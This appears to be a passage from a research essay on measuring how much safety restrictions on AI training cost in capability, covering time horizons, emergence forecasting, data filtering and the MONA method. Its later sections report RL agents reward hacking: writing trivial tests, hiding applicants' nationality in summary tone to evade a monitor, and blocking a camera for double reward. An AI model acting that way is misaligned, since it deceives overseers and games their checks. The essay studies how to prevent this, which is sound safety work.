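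GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, had an estimated horizon of two seconds. GPT-3's was nine seconds, and GPT-4's was about four minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives roughly 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That is more than 20,000 times GPT-2's horizon, or between 14 and 15 doublings.

The frontier figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model can do most of the tasks in the collection, leaving few that could show its limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) reported that its enlarged collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler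 (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These uncertainties don't undermine the comparison with GPT-2, because a factor of 2.3 is tiny next to a factor of 20,000.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks require judgment. In one, frontier models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Because of this floor effect, a laboratory that measured a restriction's effect by counting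 useful designs might find no loss of capability even in its best models.

A model with a short horizon may still be able to plan. METR's long tasks are meant to be coherent pieces of work that can't be split into independent parts, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Success takes planning, but it also takes programming knowledge and many correct steps in a row, so a model that errs slightly at each step will have a short horizon however well it plans. GPT-2 also differs from today's small models because it was trained on far less text and was not tuned to follow instructions. None of the models METR has added since March 2025 is identified as having only a few billion parameters. A current model of GPT-2's size would probably have a horizon longer than two seconds, but these data are not enough to estimate how much longer.

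Shorter tasks can raise small models' scores above zero, since almost any model can do something that takes a person two seconds. But a two-second task requires no plan, so researchers can't use it to measure how much a restriction on planning reduces performance.

The same change in horizon can also reflect different changes in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A restriction that slightly reduces ability could cut a mid-sized model's horizon from 30 minutes to 3 and look disastrous, while the same loss of ability might shorten a frontier model's horizon only modestly.

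### Strategic reasoning: indirect evidence

The awareness studies provide little evidence about whether small models can predict how an overseer will respond. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader would assess the response.

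That is more likely to be learned caution with requests that sound serious than a simple form of strategy, in which the model works out what a grader wants and provides it. Compliance fell even further, to 12.2%, when the prompt stated that the situation was real. A model trying to please a grader would have no reason to comply less in that case, but both phrases could make a request sound serious. The study also found that the models that were best at spotting tests were the least affected when a harmful request was reframed (a correlation of −0.79). If they were using their awareness to please graders, they should have reacted more strongly than the others.

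A better test would separate predicting another agent from the rest of the task. For example, a model could read what an auditor knows and wants, then name which of 1,000 accounts the auditor will check. A control version would state the auditor's rule, so the model would only have to apply it. A model that passes the control but fails the original can read the accounts and follow a rule, so its difficulty is in predicting the auditor. If a model fails both, the results show only that the task is too hard for it in other ways. Guessing among 1,000 accounts would almost never succeed, so even rare correct answers would be evidence of some ability to predict the auditor.

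### Finding a signal below the floor

Rare successes are what a method called PassUntil is designed to count. Instead of giving a model a fixed number of attempts, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let it keep trying until it succeeds once or twice. The estimated success rate is

r / K,

where r is the number of successes and K the number of attempts. They allowed up to about 100,000 attempts and found success rates as low as 1 in 100,000 in small models, where an ordinary test would have recorded zero. METR, by comparison, runs each of its tasks six times, so a model with a 1% chance of success on a task would fail all six runs 94% of the time.

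Hu and colleagues found that on some tasks these tiny rates grow with model size in a regular way:

success rate ≈ exp(−c · N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants fitted for each task. Using smaller models in the same series, they predicted how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write code, and their prediction was off by only 0.05%.

The formula shows why this could help with restrictions. With c = 2, α = 0.5 and N in billions, a model with 0.03 billion parameters succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, and one with 2.4 billion succeeds 27% of the time. If a restriction raises c by 10%, the larger model's success rate falls to 24%, while the smaller model's falls by about two thirds. That relative drop is large enough to detect fairly reliably with a dozen or so successes each from the small model with and without the restriction. Collecting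 them would take around five million attempts, which is feasible for one-line answers from such a small model but impractical for tasks that each take an agent an hour.

The method works only where random guessing scores zero, so it can't be used for the two-way choice between "test" and "deployment." Some tasks also improved faster than the formula predicts, so extrapolating from small models would underestimate how well larger models do on them. A success rate of 1 in 100,000 may also come more from producing the right words by chance than from a weak form of the skill, particularly when the answer is short.

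For multiple-choice tests, it can help to sort the questions by difficulty. Wu and Lo (2025) did this for 56 models in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, measuring performance by the probability each model gave to the right answer. Below the point where accuracy rose sharply, performance on hard questions fell with model size and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose and then dipped. These trends roughly cancelled, so the average looked flat even though performance on both groups was changing. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't" flow from. Smaller models missed the negation, giving an average probability of 29% to an answer that would be right without it and only 18% to the correct one, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

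Wu and Lo forecast when overall accuracy will rise by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, extending both, and averaging them. A similar cancellation occurs in the awareness tests. A model that scores above 0.9 on one type of prompt and near zero on another has a strong, consistent habit, but its average score looks like guessing. A restriction could change that habit considerably without changing the average.

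A third approach requires no training. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families and found that three factors, roughly general ability, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. Within a family, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve linking the factors to performance on a harder task. Using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they predicted abilities that others had called emergent. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, and found that programming ability mattered most.

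The agent result suggests that performance on longer tasks is at least partly predictable, but it is much less useful for estimating the effects of a training restriction. These forecasts rely on abilities rising and falling together, as they do in ordinary models. A restriction is meant to break that link by holding back one capacity while the others grow. If it works, the restricted model's general scores will look normal, and the curve will wrongly predict normal planning. The curves can still help a developer estimate when an unrestricted model would acquire the capacity, and so how large a model the trial needs.

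### Which capacities small models lack

The premise that small models lack a capacity fits long-horizon planning best. A model like GPT-2 has no realistic chance of completing tasks that take a person hours. It is unclear whether it fails because it cannot plan or because it gets individual steps wrong, but either way a restriction on planning would not visibly change its score. The premise could already be false for mid-sized current models, which may complete some tasks that take a person several minutes.

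The claim that small models lack evaluation awareness is mostly false for models with about 7 billion parameters or more. Below 2 billion, the capacity seems more likely to be unexpressed or very weak than absent. Whether small models lack strategic reasoning is an open question, and a developer shouldn't assume an answer either way.

These differences affect how strongly a matching score counts as evidence against a large cost. In a planning trial on a small model, matching scores may lower the probability of such a cost only from 50% to 47%, as in the earlier example. If a well-designed awareness trial on an 8-billion-parameter model has a 50% chance of revealing such a cost, matching scores lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

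## Fine-tuning small models to bring the missing capacity forward

A developer whose small models score at chance can try to give them the missing capacity early, then compare restricted and unrestricted versions that both have some of it. Snell and colleagues, who wanted to forecast when an ability would appear in larger models, found that some models score at chance when prompted but above it after fine-tuning on the task. A developer could adapt their method to estimate how much a restriction reduces capability, but fine-tuning may teach the small model exactly what the restriction kept out.

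### How the emergence law works

Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters whose makers published checkpoints from throughout training. They chose four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With prompting alone, every 3-billion-parameter checkpoint scored at or near chance on all four, while the larger models rose above chance before the end of training. Snell and colleagues could therefore make a forecast from the smallest models and check it against the others. They proceeded as follows:

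1. Take six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, from early to late in training.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on the full set of training examples for a task, then separately on a half, a quarter and so on, often down to a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data, plot the scores against pretraining loss and find the emergence point. More data moves this point toward weaker models.
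4. Fit a curve, the emergence law, to describe the movement: E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C. Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E(D) is the emergence point with that much data, and k, α and C are constants fitted for each task.
5. Extend the curve down to the five to seven solved examples that an ordinary few-shot prompt contains. The result is a forecast of the loss at which models will rise above chance without any fine-tuning.

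Suppose α is 1, k is 0.072 and C is 1.684, with natural logarithms. A prompt with five examples then gives an emergence point at a loss of 1.8 nats. Each doubling of the data raises this by 0.05, so fine-tuning on 1,280 examples, which is eight doublings, gives 2.2. Fine-tuning has therefore brought the ability forward from models with a loss of 1.8 to weaker models with a loss of 2.2.

Nobody observes the emergence point directly, so Snell and colleagues replaced E with E(D) in their performance formula and fitted all the constants at once, giving more weight to the smallest amounts of data. They also allowed for fine-tuning to raise the floor a little, because a model can pick up trivial habits from the examples. For example, always giving the most common answer in the GSM8K training set scores 2.6%.

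### How accurate the forecasts are, and how far they reach

All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point, the margin Snell and colleagues had set for success. They then removed the latest checkpoints and refitted the curve to see how far in advance they could have made the forecast.

| Benchmark | Error of the forecast (nats) | Reach in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
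| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

Reach is the training compute of the earliest model above chance divided by the training compute of the best model the forecast needed. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that these figures fall far short of the thousandfold reach OpenAI has shown for abilities already above chance. A frontier model takes far more than four times as much compute to train as a 3-billion-parameter model, so a developer would need much larger models for the trial.

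The forecasts can also fail badly. On MMLU, the error rose from 0.076 nats without the last two checkpoints to 0.66 without the last three and 2.3 without the last four. On CommonsenseQA, Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of examples at each amount of data. Fitting the curve to one set gave an error of 0.035 nats, and fitting it to the other gave 1.56. A developer comparing two versions of a model could easily mistake a difference caused by random sampling for the effect of a restriction.

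The random seed adds more random variation, as it did when Zhao and colleagues trained models on addition. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the seed also strongly affects when in training a capability appears, so the comparison needs several runs of both the restricted and unrestricted models.

A later test of fine-tuning as a forecasting tool had discouraging results, although it did not test the emergence law. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, measured how well a 1-billion-parameter model's results tracked the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model at matching points in training. On the four benchmarks that came with fine-tuning data, the small model's accuracy explained an average of 29% of the variation in the large model's accuracy after the small model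 was fine-tuned, compared with 35% without fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning small models once and comparing their scores is not enough, and that a developer would have to vary the amount of data and extrapolate, as Snell and colleagues did.

### Ranking two training corpora with small models

Snell and colleagues also came close to estimating the effect of a training restriction when they compared two versions of OpenLLaMA. OpenLLaMA's developers trained version 1 on RedPajama, an open text collection, and version 2 on a mixture of RedPajama, another web text collection and a code collection. Losses measured on different training text are not comparable, so Snell and colleagues measured both versions on the same held-out web text. Using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they forecast that version 2 would rise above chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.311 and version 1 at 2.254. The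 actual losses were 2.318 and 2.226, so they correctly identified the better corpus without using the larger models.

Estimating a restriction's effect also requires the size of the gap. The forecast gap was 0.057 nats and the true gap was 0.092, so the forecast was more than a third too low. That error matters more for a restriction, because these two corpora probably differed much more than a restricted corpus would differ from the unrestricted version. Their makers had even changed the tokenizer. If a filter delayed a capacity by 0.03 nats, a similar error could hide the delay or make it look twice as large. The forecast did rank the two corpora correctly, but this is only one comparison, and a random guess would be right half the time.

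### Using four sets of scores to price a restriction

To adapt the method, a developer would train restricted and unrestricted small models and score each with and without fine-tuning on the target capacity. The scores without fine-tuning confirm that both models start at the floor. The unrestricted model's scores after fine-tuning show whether fine-tuning brings the capacity forward. If it doesn't, the experiment can't measure the restriction's cost. If it does, the developer can measure how far the restricted model lags behind and how much extra data it needs to catch up.

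The invented restriction from the earlier example moved the emergence point from 1.8 to 1.7. Suppose it lowers the whole E(D) curve by 0.1 nats. The small models have a loss of 2.0, and scores rise by 50 points for each nat of loss below the emergence point.

| Fine-tuning examples | Unrestricted model | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| None (five in the prompt) | 25% | 25% |
| 160 | 27.5% | 25% |
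| 320 | 30% | 25% |
| 640 | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| 1,280 | 35% | 30% |
| 2,560 | 37.5% | 32.5% |

Without fine-tuning, the trial again shows no difference between the restricted and unrestricted models. With fine-tuning, the restricted model needs 1,280 examples to reach a score of 30%, while the unrestricted model needs 320. The restricted model needs four times as much data at every score above the floor, because it has to make up 0.1 nats and each doubling of the data makes up 0.05.

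The developer can convert this into extra compute by first extending both curves to the five-example prompt, which gives emergence points of 1.8 and 1.7. A large restricted model would therefore have to reach a loss 0.1 nats lower to match its unrestricted twin. On the curve that Snell and colleagues fitted to Meta's Llama 2 models, going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion lowers the loss by roughly 0.15 nats. At that rate, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats takes nearly three times as many parameters, and nearly three times the compute if the amount of training text stays the same.

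The amount of text a filtered model needs to catch up is a poor substitute for this conversion. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with individual tokens removed needed about nine times as much text as the one trained with whole documents removed. Removing tokens is the stronger filter by both measures, but the gap is much larger in training compute: removing documents set the model back by a factor of about 30, compared with the 7,000 already mentioned for removing tokens.

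Rathi and Radford also considered a large catch-up figure a good result, because it meant an attacker would struggle to restore the removed knowledge. To use the figure as a measure of lost usefulness, the developer should fine-tune and test on useful work that depends on the target capacity, such as planning a software project.

The emergence law needs some changes before it can handle restrictions. For a filter on text about AI, the developer has to measure both models' loss on text unrelated to the removed subject. Otherwise the restricted model will have a higher loss because the subject is unfamiliar, and the developer will mistake this for a change in the emergence point. A shorter optimization horizon applies during reinforcement learning, after pretraining has ended. Both versions therefore have the same pretraining loss, and the developer would have to plot scores against something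 else, perhaps the amount of reinforcement learning. Nobody knows whether the same curve would fit. The law also assumes that scores climb at the same rate however much data the developer uses. To detect a restriction that halves the slope, the developer would have to fit a separate slope for each version.

### When fine-tuning puts back what the restriction removed

The most serious problem is that the fine-tuning examples may supply what the restriction withheld. Suppose that after 320 examples the restricted model scores 26% and the unrestricted model scores 30%, but after 2,560 examples both score 37.5%. A developer who looked only at the larger amount would conclude that the restriction has no cost. But if the restriction stays in force, the large model will never receive those examples, and it will still have the full deficit. The result at 2,560 examples shows only that this much data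 is enough to undo the restriction's effect. To estimate the cost of keeping the restriction, the developer has to use the results from small amounts of data and extrapolate to zero examples.

How often this would happen depends on whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. Snell and colleagues leave this open, but their tests of LoRA hint at the second explanation. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a small, simple update to each large table of parameters. The simplest version, rank 1, builds the update for a table of 3,000 by 3,000 numbers from only 6,000 adjustable numbers instead of 9 million. On MMLU, this moved the emergence point about as far as full fine-tuning did. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* gives similar evidence from attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on as it processes each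 new one. Copying learned patterns into an earlier checkpoint could bring out a capability that the checkpoint had not yet shown.

In these cases most of the ability seems to have been in place already, with one small part missing. If a restriction removes most of what the ability is built from, a few hundred examples are unlikely to replace it, and the gap between the versions should remain after fine-tuning. If it removes only the small missing part, fine-tuning will supply that part to both versions and the gap will close, although a large restricted model would still lack it. The experiment is therefore most likely to miss the loss of ability caused by a very precisely targeted restriction.

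For factual knowledge, there is direct evidence that fine-tuning need not undo a restriction. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text relevant to biological weapons. They worried that the filtered model might do worse on their test simply because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, so they fine-tuned both models on nearly 100,000 such questions, after removing any that touched on the restricted subject. This produced the four sets of scores needed for the design above.

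| Accuracy on biological-threat questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| Filtered model | 33.9% | 35.8% |
| Gap | 9.7 points | 9.8 points |

Practice with the format raised both models' scores by about two points and left the gap unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models directly on the removed subject, using 305 million tokens, and the models were still substantially resistant to relearning it. But learning some facts doesn't teach a model the others, so a general skill, such as recognizing a test, might come back much faster.

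Developers can take the same precaution and keep restricted material out of the fine-tuning data. For a filter on text about AI, they could fine-tune both models to manage calendars and use software tools, with examples that never mention training or testing. This is harder for a restriction on planning, because every example of a good long plan demonstrates what the restriction is meant to limit. Developers could fine-tune the restricted model only with methods that the restriction allows, such as one-step rewards combined with an overseer's forecasts. It would also help to test the restricted model, before and after fine-tuning, on restricted material that the fine-tuning examples don't cover. If it improves on that material too, fine-tuning has restored more than the developer intended.

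Restrictions applied late in training may not survive even unrelated fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid it, but had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biological threats. The four-way comparison is therefore better suited to restrictions on pretraining data than to those a developer adds at the end.

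### Learning the test instead of the capacity

A fine-tuned model can also beat chance without acquiring the capacity. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of their four-option test. Three other models all answered the same 32% of the questions correctly without seeing the questions. When the researchers trained models on deliberately false documents about biology, test scores often went up. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit such cues.

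If fine-tuning teaches both versions the same trick, their scores will rise together and make the restriction's cost look too low. A developer eager to adopt the restriction might not look for this error. A simple check is to fine-tune and test another copy of each model on the answer options alone. Whatever those copies score above chance comes from tricks. It would also help to test the capacity in a different form from the fine-tuning examples.

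Long tasks have the opposite problem, because fine-tuning on one skill may not raise the score. Suppose a project succeeds only if an agent makes a sound plan, writes working code and recovers from its mistakes. A small model does these 20%, 5% and 5% of the time, so it completes 0.05% of projects. Fine-tuning on plans raises its planning success rate to 60%, but it still completes only 0.15% of projects. Most tests would record both results as zero, and would not detect a restriction that halved the model's planning ability. Snell and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that have to combine many skills. A developer could score the plans separately, or first fine-tune both versions on coding and error recovery.

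The hardest task that Snell and colleagues tried was APPS, a set of programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16%. Fine-tuning brought the ability forward here too, and they forecast that models trained on the same data would rise above chance at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to test this forecast on. Writing a program takes some planning, but it is still a single answer to a single question, which is very different from a project that takes a person hours.

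### Whether the method carries over to situational awareness

The four benchmarks have clear right answers and plenty of examples of the skill they test. The right fine-tuning data for situational awareness is much less obvious. Fine-tuning on transcripts labeled "test" or "deployment" would measure how quickly a model learns to label transcripts, which it can do partly by recognizing formats. An assistant also has to use its awareness when nobody asks about it, for instance by noticing that it cannot open an attachment and saying so instead of inventing the contents. A faster rise in labeling scores wouldn't show that the assistant had improved at this.

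It would be more informative to fine-tune on office tasks and count how often each version makes mistakes about its own situation. That would measure the targeted cost but not the benefit, since a model that understands its situation still needs a motive to scheme.

The emergence law may not suit this capacity. It describes a score that stays flat and then climbs, but the transcript scores that Nayan and colleagues measured rose slowly with model size, with no obvious threshold. If usefulness on office tasks also rises gradually, a developer would do better to skip fine-tuning and compare mid-sized models directly, using a sensitive measure.

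### Distillation, supplied documents and prompts

Fine-tuning on task examples is only one way to give a small model a capacity early. The alternatives differ in how well they work and how likely they are to undo the restriction.

| Method | Does it bring the capacity forward? | Could it undo the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on task examples | Yes, on the four benchmarks and on programming problems | Yes, if the examples contain what the restriction withheld |
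| Distillation from a stronger model | Possibly, but the small model may copy only the style | Very likely, if the stronger model is unrestricted |
| Documents in the prompt | Yes, for facts | Only while the documents are in the prompt |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Not on MMLU, with up to five examples | No, because the parameters do not change |

Distillation trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, such as its step-by-step reasoning. It is attractive for planning because people have written few good step-by-step accounts of long projects. But an unrestricted teacher passes on the habits that the restriction was meant to prevent, and a developer can't get a restricted teacher without first training the large restricted model whose cost they are trying to estimate. Snell and colleagues also point out that nobody knows whether a distilled model has the same abilities as an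 ordinary model with the same loss, so the emergence law might not apply to distilled models.

Another way to estimate a filter's cost is to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the prompt included the abstract. Suppose a model trained on data filtered to remove text about AI did office work as well as an unfiltered model once it had a page describing the date, the user and its tools. Most of the targeted cost would then come from supplying that page. A 500-token page would add 10% to the text the model has to read for tasks that average 5,000 tokens. However, this method works only for knowledge that fits on a page, and not for skills such as planning.

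Prompting is the safest method and the least effective. Snell and colleagues found that going from zero to five solved examples made no meaningful difference to the emergence point on MMLU. They also tried prefix tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a set of numbers that act like extra prompt text. It improved models that were already above chance but did not bring the ability forward. They left open whether hundreds or thousands of solved examples would work better.

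A developer can also look for early signs of a capacity without trying to bring it out. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks a circuit, a group of model components that work together, that forms shortly before the capability appears. In its experiments, the capability appeared 1.11 to 1.36 times as far into training as the warning sign, so the warning came late. The paper also advises recalibrating after any change that could affect the timing. A restriction is such a change, so a developer would first have to train a set of restricted models past the point of emergence.

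It may be more practical to measure how well a small model can follow a solution it could not have produced. Koh and colleagues gave small models the written reasoning of a much stronger model and measured how well the small models predicted each token, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was most confident about. Using models with fewer than 100 million parameters, they correctly predicted which of two training corpora would be better for a 1.2-billion-parameter model 80.8% of the time. Patel and colleagues counted how often the next token of the solution was among the small model's five best guesses. Their predictions were correct more than 85% of the time, using about 1/100,000 of the larger model's training compute. The differences between corpora appeared well before benchmark scores began to rise.

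These measurements don't change the model, so they can't undo a restriction. A developer could score restricted and unrestricted models on how well they predict the record of a frontier agent completing a long project. But both groups ranked corpora by their effect on fairly simple question-answering benchmarks, and Patel and colleagues did not test their method on agent tasks. A model trained with a filter on text about AI may also do badly at predicting a record that mentions AI testing because the vocabulary is unfamiliar, even if it would have done the work as well as an unfiltered model.

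## Testing limits on planning in simple worlds where small agents can plan

A developer can also keep the small agent as it is and make the world simple enough for it to plan. On a four-by-four grid, a simple program that stores a value for every possible position can plan dozens of moves ahead. In a world that small, researchers can train agents with short and long optimization horizons and see how much a short horizon reduces performance and what it prevents. It is harder to tell which results would also hold for a large model doing real work.

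The main example is MONA, which pairs one-step optimization with an overseer's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn a high reward for behavior that the designers did not want. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later exploit its absence.

### Two sources of foresight

An RL agent can learn to act for the future in two ways. Training can credit an action with the rewards that follow it, or an overseer can predict how useful the action will be and add that prediction to the immediate reward. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, relies only on the overseer's prediction, called approval. Writing r for reward and A for approval, the options are:

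| Method | What training maximizes when the agent acts at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … to the end of the episode |
| Purely myopic | r(i) |
| MONA | r(i) + A(i) |
| M-step version | r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + … + γ^M·r(i+M) + A(i+M+1) |

The M-step version lies between MONA and ordinary RL. It cuts off every reward past a fixed point, whereas lowering γ gradually reduces the weight of distant rewards.

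In the earlier choice between a quick fix worth 1 now and groundwork that brings a reward of 5 two steps later, a MONA agent learns to lay the groundwork if the overseer expects it to be worth 4. If the "groundwork" is disabling a sensor, the overseer sees no use in it and doesn't approve it, so the agent learns the quick fix instead. With M at 2 and γ at 0.9, the later reward counts again, at 4.05, and the agent learns to disable the sensor unless the approval at the end of the window outweighs that reward.

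Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives using a diagram with arrows from each action to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training maximizes. Such paths run through every later state and reward under ordinary RL, but only through the immediate state, its reward and the approval under MONA. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a hack for later, though it still gains from making its current action look good to the overseer. The theorem covers only incentives created by training, so a model could still acquire long-term goals in some other way.

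Two further proofs concern how much performance is lost by using a short horizon. If approval equals the true long-run value of an action under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy, so no performance is lost. If approval reflects long-run value under an expert's policy, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert. Both results assume perfect optimization. They imply that the loss depends heavily on how well the overseer can predict long-run value.

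### Two-step tasks for a language model

Farquhar and colleagues first tried MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter language models, in two tasks of two steps each. The MONA and ordinary RL agents received the same rewards. They differed only in whether training credited the first step with the reward from the second.

In the coding task, the agent read a problem in plain English, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote a program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged.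 The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

Across ten random seeds, the MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests it had never seen. To see why, using invented numbers, suppose honest and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and this score counts a tenth as much as the program's reward, as in the experiment. The agent's program passes 70% of honest tests and 100% of trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the total is 0.79 with honest tests and 1.09 with trivial ones, so ordinary RL reinforces trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.09 either way, and the agent has no reason to make its tests easy. Its programs then have to pass tests that represent the problem, so training improves its coding.

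A laboratory that judged the agent by its training reward would have concluded that the short horizon made it worse, when in fact the short horizon improved it. Any trial of this kind needs a separate measure of useful performance. The size of the improvement is less informative, because the researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer." Without that instruction, the model was already too good at such problems for RL to improve it, and some of the measured improvement may be the model recovering skills that the prompt suppressed.

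The second task was to assess loan applications. The agent first had to summarize an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The agent then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent using only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

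In all five runs, the MONA agent reached roughly that level, while the ordinary RL agent came close to a perfect score without alerting the monitor. The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. When two applications differed only in nationality, it described the finances more doubtfully for the English applicant than for the Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

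Here the short horizon lowered reward by about 0.6 points, all of which had come from using forbidden information. The researchers could tell because they had built the data themselves. With real applications, a developer would see a similar drop but not know how much of it was lost skill.

The result also depended on where approval came from. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcome of a decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary. The agent soon learned again to include nationality in the summary without the monitor detecting it, because a biased summary led the frozen copy to more profitable decisions. Basing approval on observed outcomes can therefore bring back the behavior that the restriction was meant to prevent, even though it is a tempting way to reduce the drawbacks of a short horizon.

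### Varying the horizon in a gridworld

Two steps are too few to show how cost and benefit change with the horizon, so Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and collect two rewards. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

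The agent planned by value iteration, a procedure that calculates the value of each position from the values of the positions it leads to. Each round extends the plan by one step, so the researchers could set the horizon anywhere from 1, which is MONA, to the full episode, which is ordinary RL. They based approval on a policy that always did the task as intended, and added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight.

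With perfect approval, the agent did the task properly at a horizon of 1 and learned to block the camera at long horizons. With noisy approval, it often failed at the shortest horizons and needed longer ones to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well at some intermediate horizons without any hacking.

Suppose an agent that gets no approval from an overseer needs 8 moves to push in one box and 14 to block the camera and push in both. With a planning horizon below 8, the agent can't see any reward and fails. With a horizon of 8 to 13 it does the task as intended, and from 14 it cheats. Approval lowers the horizon needed to do the task, because the overseer supplies the foresight that the agent lacks. When Farquhar and colleagues removed approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, although it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

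The range of safe horizons depended on the world. On larger grids, both the task and the hack required a longer horizon. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the safe horizon was longer when the hack required more boxes. A developer would have needed to know the hack to know any of these thresholds. Farquhar and colleagues accept that in practice developers will have to guess conservatively.

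In real work, there might be no range of planning horizons that is both safe and capable. In Camera Dropbox, cheating takes more moves than doing the task, because the agent has to block the camera before it can score twice. In a software project, the honest solution may take thousands of commands, but an agent can delete a failing test with one. If an agent needed to plan over the whole project to do it well, any horizon long enough for the honest solution would also be long enough for the hack. Almost all of the foresight would then have to come from approval.

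MONA also can't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. Only the penalty for long programs kept this from increasing the agent's reward. Developers have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge each one, which becomes harder as a single action can accomplish more.

### When the overseer has to learn

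The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that could already do the task, and no real overseer could offer such approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with two trained classifiers. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behavior, and the other predicted whether it would lead to a hack. The approval was the first prediction minus the second.

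| Agent | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original study, so they are not an independent replication. The third comes from Heath's own small runs.

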